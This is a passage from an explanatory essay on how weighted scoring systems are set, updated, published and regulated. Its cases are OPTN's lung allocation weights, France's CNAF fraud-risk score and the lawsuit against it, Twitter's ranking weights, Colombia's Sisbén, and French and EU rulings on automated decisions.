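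Patient groups objected. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) argued in a letter that the problem had largely resolved itself, and cited modelling that predicted more deaths among the hardest-to-match candidates. A public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* complains that the board took five points from the biology category. Anybody can check that figure against the published weights, which show that biology lost 0.83 points and that the rest came from the other goals. The commenter's concern about hard-to-match candidates doesn't depend on the figure.

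### When constants go stale

A fixed weight can become wrong as circumstances change. The blood type points are based on donors whose lungs were recovered in 2019, and would need updating if the mix of donors changed. The committee rejected two other scales because they relied on how urgent candidates' cases were at one point in time, and it feared it would constantly have to adjust them to catch up.

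Changes in practice can also make a score inaccurate. As heart surgery became safer, EuroSCORE, a European score for the risk of dying after a heart operation, came to predict nearly twice as many deaths as occurred.

The owner of a stale system can choose between four kinds of update, from the smallest to the largest:

| Update | What changes | Sign that it may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | the cut-off | the order of cases looks right, but too many or too few pass |
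| Recalibrate | one or two numbers that convert totals into probabilities | the order looks right, but the stated probabilities are too high or too low |
| Refit | the weights | a criterion predicts the outcome better or worse than it used to |
| Retrain | the criterion scores, and perhaps how they combine | cases with identical scores need different verdicts |

Suppose only 70 per cent of the claims to which a claim checker gives a probability of 0.8 now turn out to be true. The odds for those claims should be 7 to 3 instead of 4 to 1, so the owner multiplies all the odds by 7/12. A claim at 12 to 1, or about 0.92, drops to 7 to 1, or 0.875. Keeping the old probabilities and raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.873 would give the same verdicts, but recalibrating is better when people read the probability itself. Neither step changes the order of the claims, so neither can correct a checker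 that has begun to rank false claims above true ones.

The Framingham score, which predicts heart disease, was developed in a mostly white town in Massachusetts. In 2001 Ralph D'Agostino and colleagues found that it worked reasonably well for white and black Americans but overestimated the risk for Japanese American and Hispanic men and Native American women. After they recalibrated it, adjusting for these groups' average risk factors and rates of disease, it worked well for them too. They kept the weights the same because the risk factors had similar relative effects in each group.

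Smaller updates also need less data. Recalibrating means estimating one or two numbers, while refitting means estimating one for each criterion, so an owner with 50 new cases can recalibrate with some confidence but probably not refit. With plenty of cases, she can try each update in turn and stop when the next one no longer improves results on held-back cases.

The lung score combines numbers fitted to data with numbers that people chose. Its urgency rating comes from a statistical model of survival. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution Workgroup Meeting Summary* (2020) records that statisticians refitted the survival models behind the older score that year, after removing four factors that did not help to predict deaths. New data on deaths can show that such a model needs refitting, but not that urgency deserves 25 points, so changing that number needs a decision by people with the authority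 to set priorities.

### Making a revision

Suppose the claim checker's owner wants to move 0.1 of weight from reliability to corroboration. She should first write down a reason that someone could later check against cases, such as "The checker rejects well-corroborated claims from small outlets" rather than "to improve balance". She should also say whether she has changed her mind about what matters or is correcting an error, since an error in the reliability scores calls for a different remedy.

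Next she lists the stored cases whose verdicts change. In the earlier example, only case 1 did. She then runs a sensitivity test to see how much the verdicts depend on the exact figure. On those four claims, moving any amount above 0.02 gives the same verdicts as moving 0.1, so she doesn't need to justify choosing 0.1 over 0.05. With more claims, she would probably find some that pass with one figure and fail with the other, and an editor should read those. She should also break the results down by kind of claim and work out how many points each kind can earn. For the lung score, working out the possible points would have revealed the 0.455.

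She also has to look for other rules that use the totals, like the newsroom alert in the earlier example. OPTN's 2021 plan, for instance, offered a donor's kidney or liver along with the lungs to candidates with a score of at least 28. Pending cases need a rule as well. In 2023 OPTN withdrew exception requests that were waiting for a decision on a candidate's biology score. If it had already approved an exception, the candidate kept whichever score was higher.

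Someone other than the proposer should approve each change. The owner then releases it under a new version number and date, keeps the old constants, and attaches the version to every verdict. The owner also sets a review date and decides what to measure. For the 2023 amendment, OPTN planned a report after three months and annual reports afterwards, with separate results for before and after each change. Its 2025 amendment expires 12 months after taking effect unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it. An expiry date is stronger than a promise to review because the old weights return if nobody acts.

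### Slow procedures and organised interests

This procedure takes time, and a bad weight may harm people in the meantime. The American Society of Transplantation (AST, 2021), commenting on the original plan, asked whether every weight change would have to go through OPTN's twice-yearly public consultations. A change in 2023 did not, and OPTN took only about 11 weeks to get from the monitoring report to the amendment.

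In 2025 the board used an emergency procedure that postponed public comment until after the change. It voted on 20 November, but the new period in OPTN's monitoring plan starts on 7 May 2026, more than five months later, which would have left time for two weeks of consultation. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* says that the medical experts on the lung committee unanimously opposed the change. OPTN's paper describes the change as one of several options that the committee had reviewed.

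Consultation also has a weakness, because organised groups can take part more easily than other people. In the AHP exercise, efficient placement ranked low except among respondents from the organisations that recover and place organs. If more of their staff had answered, the average weight on efficiency would probably have been higher. Their answers may reflect knowledge of how organs go to waste as well as their own convenience, and no one can tell from the weight alone how much each contributed. Patient groups also organise, and for the 2026 consultation Lung Transplant Foundation offered supporters an automated letter that took a minute to send.

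The number of letters is therefore a poor guide to what most people want. A survey of randomly chosen patients and members of the public would be a better guide, though it would cost more and many respondents would know little about transplants. A cheaper safeguard is to report the answers separately for each group, as OPTN did for the AHP exercise, so readers can see whose priorities the final weights resemble.

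## What happens once the weights are public?

OPTN published its weights for debate before using them, whereas the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) kept its weights secret for years. CNAF is the French fund that pays family, housing and low-income benefits to 13.8 million households. Its software scores every household each month for the risk of a large overpayment, and inspectors use the ranking to choose whom to check. CNAF published the weights of a new version in January 2026, and its opponents were quoting them in court about two weeks later.

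### How the French score came into the open

La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association, asked CNAF for the source code in 2022. One of its lawyers recounts in Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF* that the fund refused because it thought publication would undermine the fight against fraud. In December 2022, the commission that advises on access to official documents said CNAF could withhold the version in use but had to release older ones. The fund handed over two in 2023, after blacking out the criteria it still used. In one earlier version, the coefficients ranged from −0.81 to +0.89.

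The association ran simulations with the old code and reported that a household's score rose as it accumulated signs of hardship. In October 2024, it and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to abolish the system.

On 15 January 2026 CNAF put the code of its new model online. According to CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), a press dossier, the release covers the variables, their coefficients and how they combine into a score. But the lawsuit concerned the previous model, which the fund built in 2018 and used from late 2019. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a court filing signed on 30 January, says that CNAF was still defending the secrecy of its code in a brief of 20 January, which did not mention the publication. The fund had not yet answered a request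 for the 2018 weights. A household inspected in 2023 could therefore study the formula for future checks, but not the one that had selected it.

### From a coefficient to an odds ratio

The new score predicts whether a household has received at least €600 too much over at least six months. In the fund's sample, 18 per cent of households had. The score comes from logistic regressions, the kind of formula that Cao and colleagues fitted to the choices of language models. The weighted sum is the logarithm of the odds, so adding a coefficient b to the sum multiplies the odds by e^b, which statisticians call the odds ratio:

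odds ratio = e^b, and b = ln(odds ratio)

A coefficient of 0 gives an odds ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The earlier coefficients of −0.81 and +0.89 give odds ratios of about 0.44 and 2.44.

CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026*, the technical note on the new model, gives odds ratios for every variable. One variable is the prime d'activité, a top-up for people on low earnings. A household that received more than €250 a month of it over the past year has an odds ratio of 2.7 compared with one that received none, so the coefficient is about 0.99. Suppose a household's other characteristics give it a probability of 18 per cent:

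- odds without the top-up: 0.18 / 0.82 = 0.22
- odds with it: 0.22 × 2.7 = 0.59
- probability with it: 0.59 / 1.59 = 0.37

The probability roughly doubles rather than rising 2.7 times, a difference that is easy to miss, even for the fund. The new model also includes repeated downward corrections to a household's declared income. CNAF's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), the minutes of its ethics committee, states that such corrections multiply the risk by 2.9. That figure is an odds ratio, so a household at 16 per cent would rise to about 36 per cent, which is 2.2 times as high, and one at 50 per cent would rise only to about 74 per cent.

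An odds ratio also describes a variable's effect with all the other variables held constant, so it can differ a lot from the result of a simple comparison of households. The table shows some of the published figures for households before a recent reform of income declarations. The last two columns give the share of households with a large overpayment.

| Situation | Odds ratio | In this situation | In the comparison group |
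|---|---|---|---|
| Top-up above €250 a month | 2.7 | 42% | 11% |
| A child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 32% | 17% |
| Family allowances above €525 a month | 0.8 | 29% | 19% |
| Support project for minimum-income recipients | 0.9 | 30% | 17% |
| Student keeping housing over the summer | 1.8 | 17% | 18% |

The raw percentages in the first row give an odds ratio of about 5.9. The fitted figure is less than half that because these households also tend to have other characteristics that raise the score. In the third row the direction reverses. Families with the largest allowances have large overpayments more often than families with none, yet this variable lowers their score, while others, such as the total amount of benefits, raise it. A reader who saw only the 0.8 might conclude that the formula gives large families lower scores overall. SpamAssassin's developers gave the same warning about fitted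 scores, and here it means that the weights alone can't show which groups end up near the top of the list.

### Frozen weights in a changing mixture

Since March 2025, recipients of the top-up and of the minimum income (RSA) have received income declarations already filled in with data from employers and social insurance bodies. This should prevent many errors, but inspectors look back two years. CNAF therefore fitted one model with 17 variables for the months before the reform and another with 11 for the months after it, and combines them:

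score = (months before × model 1 + months after × model 2) / 24

Newer files have a smaller divisor. Suppose that model 1 gives a household 0.30, model 2 gives it 0.40, and nothing about the household changes:

| Date of score | Months before | Months after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 14 | 10 | 0.342 |
| October 2026 | 5 | 19 | 0.379 |
| March 2027 | 0 | 24 | 0.400 |

The household's score rises on a timetable, even though no one edits a coefficient. The influence of individual criteria changes too. The amount of RSA a household receives counts only in model 1, so it will stop counting in March 2027. The odds ratio for having a child over 19 is 1.5 in model 1 and 2.1 in model 2, so that criterion will count for more.

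Five local offices introduced the pre-filled declarations in October 2024. In January 2026 the same household would have scored 0.363 there instead of 0.342, although CNAF had deliberately excluded addresses from its variables. The difference has a reasonable explanation, since people in those places had declared their income differently for five months. Outsiders can find this kind of side effect only with the full formula.

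CNAF fits its weights and then freezes them for several years. It says it doesn't update the model with the results of checks because this could create a feedback loop. If a model sent inspectors mainly to RSA recipients, they would find overpayments mainly among RSA recipients, and a refit on those cases would send still more inspectors there. But CNAF also audits 6,000 randomly chosen files every year, and it fitted the new model to 12,000 of these. It could refit every year on the random audits without creating the loop, so its argument applies only to refitting on targeted checks.

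The frozen weights became outdated. The data behind the 2018 model ended in March 2017, but the fund was still using that model in 2025, after major reforms of the top-up and of housing benefit. The data for its replacement end in March 2023, before declarations were pre-filled, so the fund had to estimate how pre-filling would change the errors. The €600 limit for a large error is also the same as in 2018, although benefits have risen with inflation, so errors that are smaller in real terms now count as large.

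### What the campaigners did with the numbers

La Quadrature du Net and its partners went through the published table variable by variable. French law prohibits discrimination on grounds that include family situation and vulnerability due to a person's economic circumstances. In their filing, they argue that any such criterion with an odds ratio above 1 means the score treats people less favourably and so discriminates directly. Their examples include a partner without work (1.3), a child over 19 (1.5 and 2.1 in the two models) and more than €1,400 a month in benefits (1.9 and 2.9). The campaigners also learned from the code that the variable for children who are students applies only from the age of 16, a detail missing from the technical note.

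The test of "above 1" has a technical weakness, because an odds ratio depends on the comparison group. These are the model 1 figures for income, as a multiple of the minimum wage, with two choices of that group:

| Income | Compared with no income | Compared with twice the minimum wage or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 to 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 2 or more | 0.5 | 1 |

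Both columns produce the same scores if the model's constant changes to match. A household with no income has a neutral weight in the first column and twice the odds in the second. The campaigners would do better to rely on the gap between groups, which no choice of comparison group can remove. They point out that the odds ratio falls to 0.5 for the highest incomes, but don't mention the 0.8 for households with about half the minimum wage, which lowers those households' scores.

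Another of their examples is child maintenance, which has an odds ratio of 1.9. The ratio applies to households that report receiving maintenance and to those that report receiving none, but not to those for whom the question is irrelevant. Since the question appears in the quarterly declarations for RSA and the top-up, the variable probably identifies people who file those declarations more than it identifies separated parents. If so, it counts the top-up a second time. In model 1, a household that receives €300 a month of the top-up and no other benefit has odds ratios of 2.7 for the top-up, 1.5 for total benefits above €200 and 1.9 for the maintenance question, which together multiply its odds by about 7.7.

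### How the fund defends its variables

CNAF kept a sensitive variable only if benefit rules could explain its link to overpayments. It rejected gender and address because no benefit rule justified using them. It removed nationality as too sensitive, even though some benefit rules depend on it. It kept children's ages because entitlements end at certain ages. Disability benefits also passed this test, but CNAF dropped them after finding that they didn't improve the predictions. It also excluded how often people log in or contact their office, and the results of earlier checks.

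CNAF argues that its model cannot avoid using economic circumstances, because the benefits most prone to error depend on income. According to Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là*, the fund says that removing RSA and the top-up would leave the model unable to detect the situations in which errors are most common. The fund adds that the model targets households with no income less than random selection would, since people with small and irregular earnings make more mistakes.

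The campaigners reply that the fund may need a family's income to calculate a benefit, but that this doesn't automatically justify using it to decide whose home to inspect. This seems to be the main disagreement, and neither the coefficients nor their accuracy can settle it. If low-paid people make more errors because the forms are complicated, the fund could check these people more often or simplify the forms. Claimants' representatives on its ethics committee asked for more help with declarations, and the fund agreed that this was essential.

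CNAF also stresses, correctly, that the score accounts for less than 1 per cent of its checks, but 92 per cent of the 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic comparisons of data. The score led to 166,000 checks and, by the fund's count, to 46 per cent of all in-person checks. (The fund also says that a third of the 166,000 took place in person, which would make the share about 61 per cent of the 91,000 in-person checks.) Only 7 per cent of the checks based on the score ended in a finding of fraud.

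Inspectors make the final choice and may consider other factors, such as travel. The fund says they don't see the scores, but their list is in order of score. The campaigners quote minutes from November 2025 in which CNAF acknowledged that inspectors check the top 1 per cent almost exhaustively. One per cent of 13.8 million households is 138,000, not far below the number of score-based checks in a year, so the ranking seems to decide most of those checks.

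### Who ends up at the top of the list

In October 2025 CNAF's statisticians examined which groups the scores select. They compared the 5 per cent of households with the highest scores to all recipients. They made the same comparison for the 2018 model, for the households checked because of that model in 2024, and for households chosen simply because they received the highest benefits. CNAF gave the study to its ethics committee. Some of the organisations suing CNAF sit on that committee, and they submitted the study to the court.

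According to La Quadrature du Net, single parents, especially single mothers, are over-represented among the highest scores, as are households with children, couples with at least one foreign partner and families receiving the allowance for a disabled child. The model doesn't include gender, nationality or any disability benefit, so these groups must differ from other recipients in characteristics that it does include, and removing the sensitive variables didn't remove the differences. The committee's minutes record that, for most benefits and groups, the new model's selection hardly differs from the 2018 model's.

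According to the filing, CNAF told the court that its own study was not reliable or significant evidence of discrimination. The campaigners answer that the study covered all recipients, and that checks based on the score reached only 1.9 per cent of households in 2021, nearly all of which would fall within the top 5 per cent of scores. This makes the study relevant, but over-representation alone doesn't show that the model is wrong about anyone. The committee's minutes refer to a document in which single-parent families have a much higher risk of large overpayments. A committee member remarked that no algorithm can satisfy every standard of fairness at once. As in Amsterdam, it matters which measure people want to equalise between groups, and the reported figures don't show how often the model wrongly flags each group.

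The Défenseur des droits, an independent rights authority, sent the court its observations in October 2025. They are unpublished, but Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* quotes passages that journalists had seen. According to these passages, the system "appears" to check the poorest people excessively, and a presumption of indirect discrimination "seems" established. Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a statement from the coalition, says that the authority "confirmed" serious discrimination, which is stronger than the quoted wording. The observations also predate the new model's introduction by three months.

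Génération-NT expected a public hearing in spring 2026. The Conseil d'État does not appear to have published a ruling by early October.

### When a company publishes the formula but not the numbers

In its 2023 documentation, Twitter (now X) gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a report of a post a weight of −369. Each weight is multiplied by the probability that the user will take that action, and reports are rare. A 0.1 per cent chance of a report lowers a post's score by 0.37, which a 74 per cent chance of a like would cancel out. According to the documentation, Twitter originally set the weights so that each action contributed about equally on average, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's own measures of success. A reader who does not know the typical probabilities could easily mistake the weights for the company's priorities.

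The Knight Institute pointed out in its analysis of that release that Twitter had not published the trained models or the data. Outsiders could see how the system combined its predictions, but they could not reproduce a prediction for a particular post.

xAI removed the hand-made inputs, but the code it released in January 2026 still describes a weighted sum of the transformer's predictions, with constant weights that are negative for actions such as blocking or reporting. The code names these weights but omits the file containing their values. Readers could learn that a reply raises a post's score and a block lowers it, but not how many replies offset one block, which is the kind of ratio Facebook's staff had argued about.

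CNAF released more than either company because its criterion scores come directly from a household's file and need no trained model. Anyone who knows a household's circumstances can calculate its score. But according to Clubic, La Quadrature du Net complained that CNAF withheld the data it used to estimate the coefficients. Without that data, outsiders can't refit the model to check whether 2.7 is a stable estimate or whether a model without RSA would predict nearly as well. Publishing thousands of families' financial records would create other problems, but the fund could let independent researchers run these tests on its premises.

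### Does publication help people cheat?

A memo by CGT Finances, a trade union organisation, quotes the traditional argument for secrecy, that fraudsters who knew the criteria could construct files to avoid them. The best-known evidence for this concern comes from Colombia. In the 1990s its government introduced Sisbén, a poverty score from 0 to 100 based on a household survey of characteristics such as housing, education and possessions. Municipalities carried out the surveys, and households in towns generally needed a score of 47 or less to qualify for the main programmes.

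In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) examined how the scores were distributed. If nobody manipulates the scores, there should be about as many households just above a cut-off as just below it. In the early years the distribution was fairly smooth. After local officials obtained the formula in the late 1990s, a sharp drop appeared exactly at the cut-off of 47, with far more households just below it than just above. A change in living standards could shift the whole distribution, but it wouldn't explain a drop at that exact score. The drop was larger in municipalities with more competitive mayoral elections, which suggests that politicians or their staff altered answers to win votes.

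This is good evidence that people will exploit a known formula when they control the inputs and a single point makes a large difference. It is weaker evidence against publishing the formula, because in Colombia the officials who filled in the surveys got hold of it, and keeping it from everyone else would not have stopped them. Researchers could see the bunching because they knew where the cut-off was.

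CNAF's ranking, by contrast, has no fixed cut-off just below which a household is safe, and much of the information comes from employers or from the fund's own payments. A family can't make a 20-year-old child younger, and it gains nothing by giving up benefits to lower its score. The variable for income corrections is easier to manipulate. It applies to households that lower their pre-filled income by more than €150 a month on average in at least two declarations, if a specialist unit has not examined the corrections. Someone who wants to hide income now has a reason to keep the average correction just below €150. The fund can look for bunching at that amount, as Camacho and Conover did at 47, and either move the limit or send more of those corrections to the unit. Honest mistakes are a larger part of the fund's work than fraud, and people who make them can only use the weights to see where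 errors are likely.

Secrecy doesn't prevent gaming either. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) added words typical of legitimate mail to spam messages. Without any feedback from the filters, they got half of the blocked messages past two kinds of trained filter by adding at most 150 words. When they could send test messages and see the results, 30 words were enough. A spammer can do this without seeing the weights, given some idea of what ordinary mail looks like.

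A hidden formula may not stay hidden. Tramèr and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that anyone who can submit cases to a logistic regression and see exact probabilities can work out its coefficients. Each reply gives one linear equation, because the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of known inputs. A model with 17 numerical inputs and a constant has 18 unknowns, so 18 well-chosen queries are enough. CNAF doesn't show households their scores, so outsiders can't do this to its model, but a commercial service that returns a precise score to every customer gradually reveals its weights.

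Retraining can close a loophole once the labelled data contain enough examples of cheating, but it can also open one, as when spammers send messages designed to mislead a filter that learns automatically. Publishing the weights makes some attacks easier, particularly on criteria that people can meet without changing what those criteria are supposed to measure. The system's owner could still publish the weights and verify those criteria more thoroughly, or use random checks so that no score guarantees avoiding one.

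### Seeing the weights and noticing mistakes

Supporters of publication often assume that people will supervise a system better if they can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested this in experiments with about 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions.

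Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output for a new apartment. But seeing the weights did not lead people to follow the model more closely when that would have improved their estimates. It also made them worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, such as the one it made for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment's unusual features.

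The participants were not professionals, and an experienced benefits inspector might do better. Still, CNAF has little reason, given this result, to expect that showing inspectors the odds ratios would help them notice when the ranking is wrong about a family. A warning that a file is unusual might be more useful. The campaigners, by contrast, had two weeks and a lawyer, were looking for a pattern across the whole formula, and already suspected that something was wrong. An inspector working through a list of files has none of these advantages.

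Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue more broadly in *Seeing without Knowing* that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it, and that neither gives anyone the power to change it. Transparency lets others see what an institution does, but accountability also requires that someone answer for it and that someone else be able to demand a correction. One of the ten limitations they list is that a system may have changed by the time anyone inspects it. The people whom CNAF's 2018 model selected have this problem, as did readers of Twitter's 2023 weights, which the company could change at any time.

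The coalition is blunter about power in its statement. It welcomes the published code but says that transparency alone isn't enough. The campaigners gained from having the weights, because they could replace a general suspicion with specific numbers that the fund had to defend, but they still need a court to force a change. The code also leaves out some of what they need to know. CNAF plans to measure which groups its inspectors actually check, how many checks turn up an overpayment, and how the model compares with random selection. It promises to share its monitoring results with the ethics committee, whose job is to help the fund identify risks, and says that they may lead to corrections.

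## What does the law require of weights and of systems that change their own rules?

The lawsuit against CNAF is about discrimination, but French law also limits how an administration's software may change. If software alone decides a person's case, someone responsible must have approved the rules it applies. The Conseil constitutionnel, the court that checks French statutes against the constitution, set this limit in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), when it reviewed a new law on personal data.

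### The French rule on self-revising algorithms

The law let administrations make decisions about individuals based solely on an algorithm. A group of senators objected that a self-learning algorithm can revise the rules it applies, so officials would no longer know which rules had produced a decision. They added that the government has to publish its regulations, but nobody could publish such rules in advance.

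The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the law but spelled out its limits. The algorithm must apply rules and criteria that the controller (the body responsible for the system) has defined in advance. The controller must also keep control of the algorithm as it changes, so that the controller can explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. The Conseil therefore concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the controller's review and approval can't be the sole basis of a decision.

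Retraining is therefore lawful if a responsible person checks and approves the new version before it decides any cases. A benefits office could refit its weights every year with such approval, but it could not copy SpamAssassin's nightly job, which commits new scores without anyone looking at them, or SpamAssassin's classifier, which trains itself on incoming mail.

The Conseil didn't say how thorough the check must be. An official might approve a model with a thousand variables after seeing only its accuracy on test cases. That may count as approval, but the official would still have trouble explaining a particular decision in detail. With a complex model, the duty to explain is therefore probably harder to meet than the duty to check.

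The decision lists three further conditions for relying on an algorithm alone:

- The administration must tell people that it used an algorithm and describe its main characteristics on request. If it can't do so without revealing a protected secret, it can't rely on that algorithm alone.
- People must be able to appeal to the administration, which then has to reconsider the case without relying exclusively on the algorithm.
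- The algorithm must not use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion or trade union membership.

These conditions apply only to fully automated decisions. CNAF's staff make the final choice of whom to inspect, so the fund can argue that the conditions don't cover its score.

### Weights on request, and an exception for universities

The duty to describe the algorithm is wider, because it also covers decisions an official takes with an algorithm's help. This duty is in the French code on relations between the public and the administration. A 2017 decree lists what a person can ask for: how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, the operations it carried out, and the parameters, with any weighting of them, that it applied to that person's situation.

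If a public body ran the claim checker, it would therefore have to show in its answer about case 1 how the three weights and the claim's scores produced the total of 6.1. The words "where applicable" matter for trained models, because a language model that gives the verdict directly has no separate scoring weights to disclose.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) describes APB, a French national system that began assigning students to university courses in 2011. When a course without selective entry had too many applicants, APB ranked them by education district, order of preference and family situation, in that order of importance, and broke ties by lottery. In 2017 France's data protection authority ordered the ministry to correct several breaches of the law. These included that the algorithm made decisions without human involvement,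 and that students who complained received a standard letter with no information about how it worked.

The ministry replaced APB with Parcoursup in 2018. Each university now ranks its own applicants, and a national algorithm sends offers, adjusting the order to meet quotas for scholarship holders and for students from other districts. The law provides for the release of the national algorithm's source code, but it exempted the universities' algorithms from the usual disclosure duties to keep the examiners' deliberations secret. Outsiders could therefore study how the platform distributed offers, but not how much weight a university gave to a mathematics mark.

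A students' union, UNEF, challenged the exemption. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld it in April 2020, subject to a reservation. Applicants can ask for the criteria and the educational reasons behind the decision on their own application. Under the reservation, each university must also publish a report after the admissions round, stating the criteria it used and how far it relied on an algorithm.

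The reservation doesn't mention weights. Suppose two universities report that they considered mathematics marks, French marks and a letter of motivation. Their reports could be identical even if one gave the letter 5 per cent of the weight and the other gave it 50 per cent.

### When a score is already a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies as well as public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to.

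SCHUFA, a German company, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the estimates to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It gave her the score and a broad description of the method, but refused to disclose the criteria and their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. Jeffrey recommended roughly this division of labour for scientists, who would supply a probability and leave others to act on it.

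The Court of Justice of the European Union, or CJEU (2023), ruled that calculating the score can itself be the decision. The German court had found that banks refused loans to consumers with low scores in almost all cases. The score, which SCHUFA had produced automatically, therefore played a determining role. Jeffrey's scheme assumes that the doctor and the vet each set their own standard of evidence, which banks don't really do if they nearly always follow the score.

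The Court also warned of "a lacuna in legal protection", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. If the bank's refusal counted as the only decision, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The test is close to what earlier sections called effective weight. A bank might give the score a weight of only 0.2 in its formula, beside income and savings. If a low score still pushes nearly every applicant below the bank's threshold, the score determines the outcome despite its small nominal weight. The CJEU gave no percentage at which a score becomes determining, so it is unclear whether a score that decides 60 per cent of cases meets the test.

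German law also lets lenders use such a score only if the data are demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a scientifically recognised statistical method and the score doesn't rest exclusively on addresses. A designer who chose weights by intuition would struggle to demonstrate that relevance. However, the German court doubted that this statute was compatible with the GDPR, because it regulates only the use of scores, not their calculation.

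### Why a formula is not an explanation

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what people can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how it had assessed her, Dun & Bradstreet told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit, contradicting the result the phone company had received.

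Even if the statement about equal weighting was true, she could learn very little from it. Criteria with equal weights can have very unequal effects, as Dawes's admissions example showed, so she would also have needed to know the scale of each criterion and her own score on it.

An expert appointed by the Viennese court said the company should disclose her data, the formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

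The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company can't satisfy that right just by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The right exists to let people contest the decision, which they can't do without understanding the reasons for it.

According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. With fixed weights, this takes one division:

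change needed in a criterion = (threshold − total) / weight

Case 3 in the claim checker scored 5.9 against a threshold of 6.0:

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Score at which the claim would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.5 | 9 | 9.2 |
| Directness | 0.3 | 4 | 4.33 |
| Corroboration | 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The owner could tell the author of the claim that slightly better corroboration would have been enough. The author can understand this without seeing the formula and can contest it by pointing to a confirmation the checker missed.

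The owner of a trained model can answer the same question by changing one input at a time and running the model again, so the judgment doesn't forbid such models. But she needs the version that made the decision. If she has retrained the model and deleted that version, she can describe only what the new one would have done. So the requirement to explain what was "actually applied" is also a reason to attach a version number to every verdict.

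Companies can't refuse access just by citing trade secrets. They must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also rejected national laws, such as an Austrian one, that as a general rule deny access when it would reveal a trade secret.

### Planned and unplanned changes under the AI Act

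The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats planned changes to high-risk systems differently from unplanned ones. High-risk systems include many that assess people for credit or public benefits. Before putting one on the market, the provider must carry out a "conformity assessment" to check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's purpose.

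For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act requires no new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. A provider might document a plan to refit the weights every January on random audits, keep each weight within a stated range, and withdraw any version that wrongly flags more than a stated share of cases. An unplanned change, even to a single constant, may need a new assessment if, for example, it makes the system much less accurate for one group.

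Unlike the French rule, the Act doesn't require a person to approve each planned change. A French benefits office would have to satisfy both. Even if its plan had passed the assessment, an official would still have to approve every new version before that version could decide claims alone.

Hand-set weights may fall outside the Act. According to its preamble, the definition of an AI system should not cover systems that only execute rules defined solely by people. An office that chose its weights by hand could therefore have fewer duties than one that fitted them to data, even if the two formulas were identical.

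In 2026, legislators postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

### Public code in Spain and a secret score in Wisconsin

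While the Austrian customer wanted to understand a decision about herself, Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, wanted to check a program on everyone's behalf. The program, BOSCO, determines whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill, and Civio believed it was rejecting people who were entitled to one. The government refused to release the source code, citing intellectual property and security, and the lower courts upheld the refusal. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio and ordered access to the code.

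BOSCO is supposed to apply conditions set by a regulation, which already shows what the government considers important. The code is useful because outsiders can compare it with the regulation and find conditions that a programmer misread or left out. An explanation given to one rejected household would probably not reveal such a mistake, because it would cover only how the program treated that household's case.

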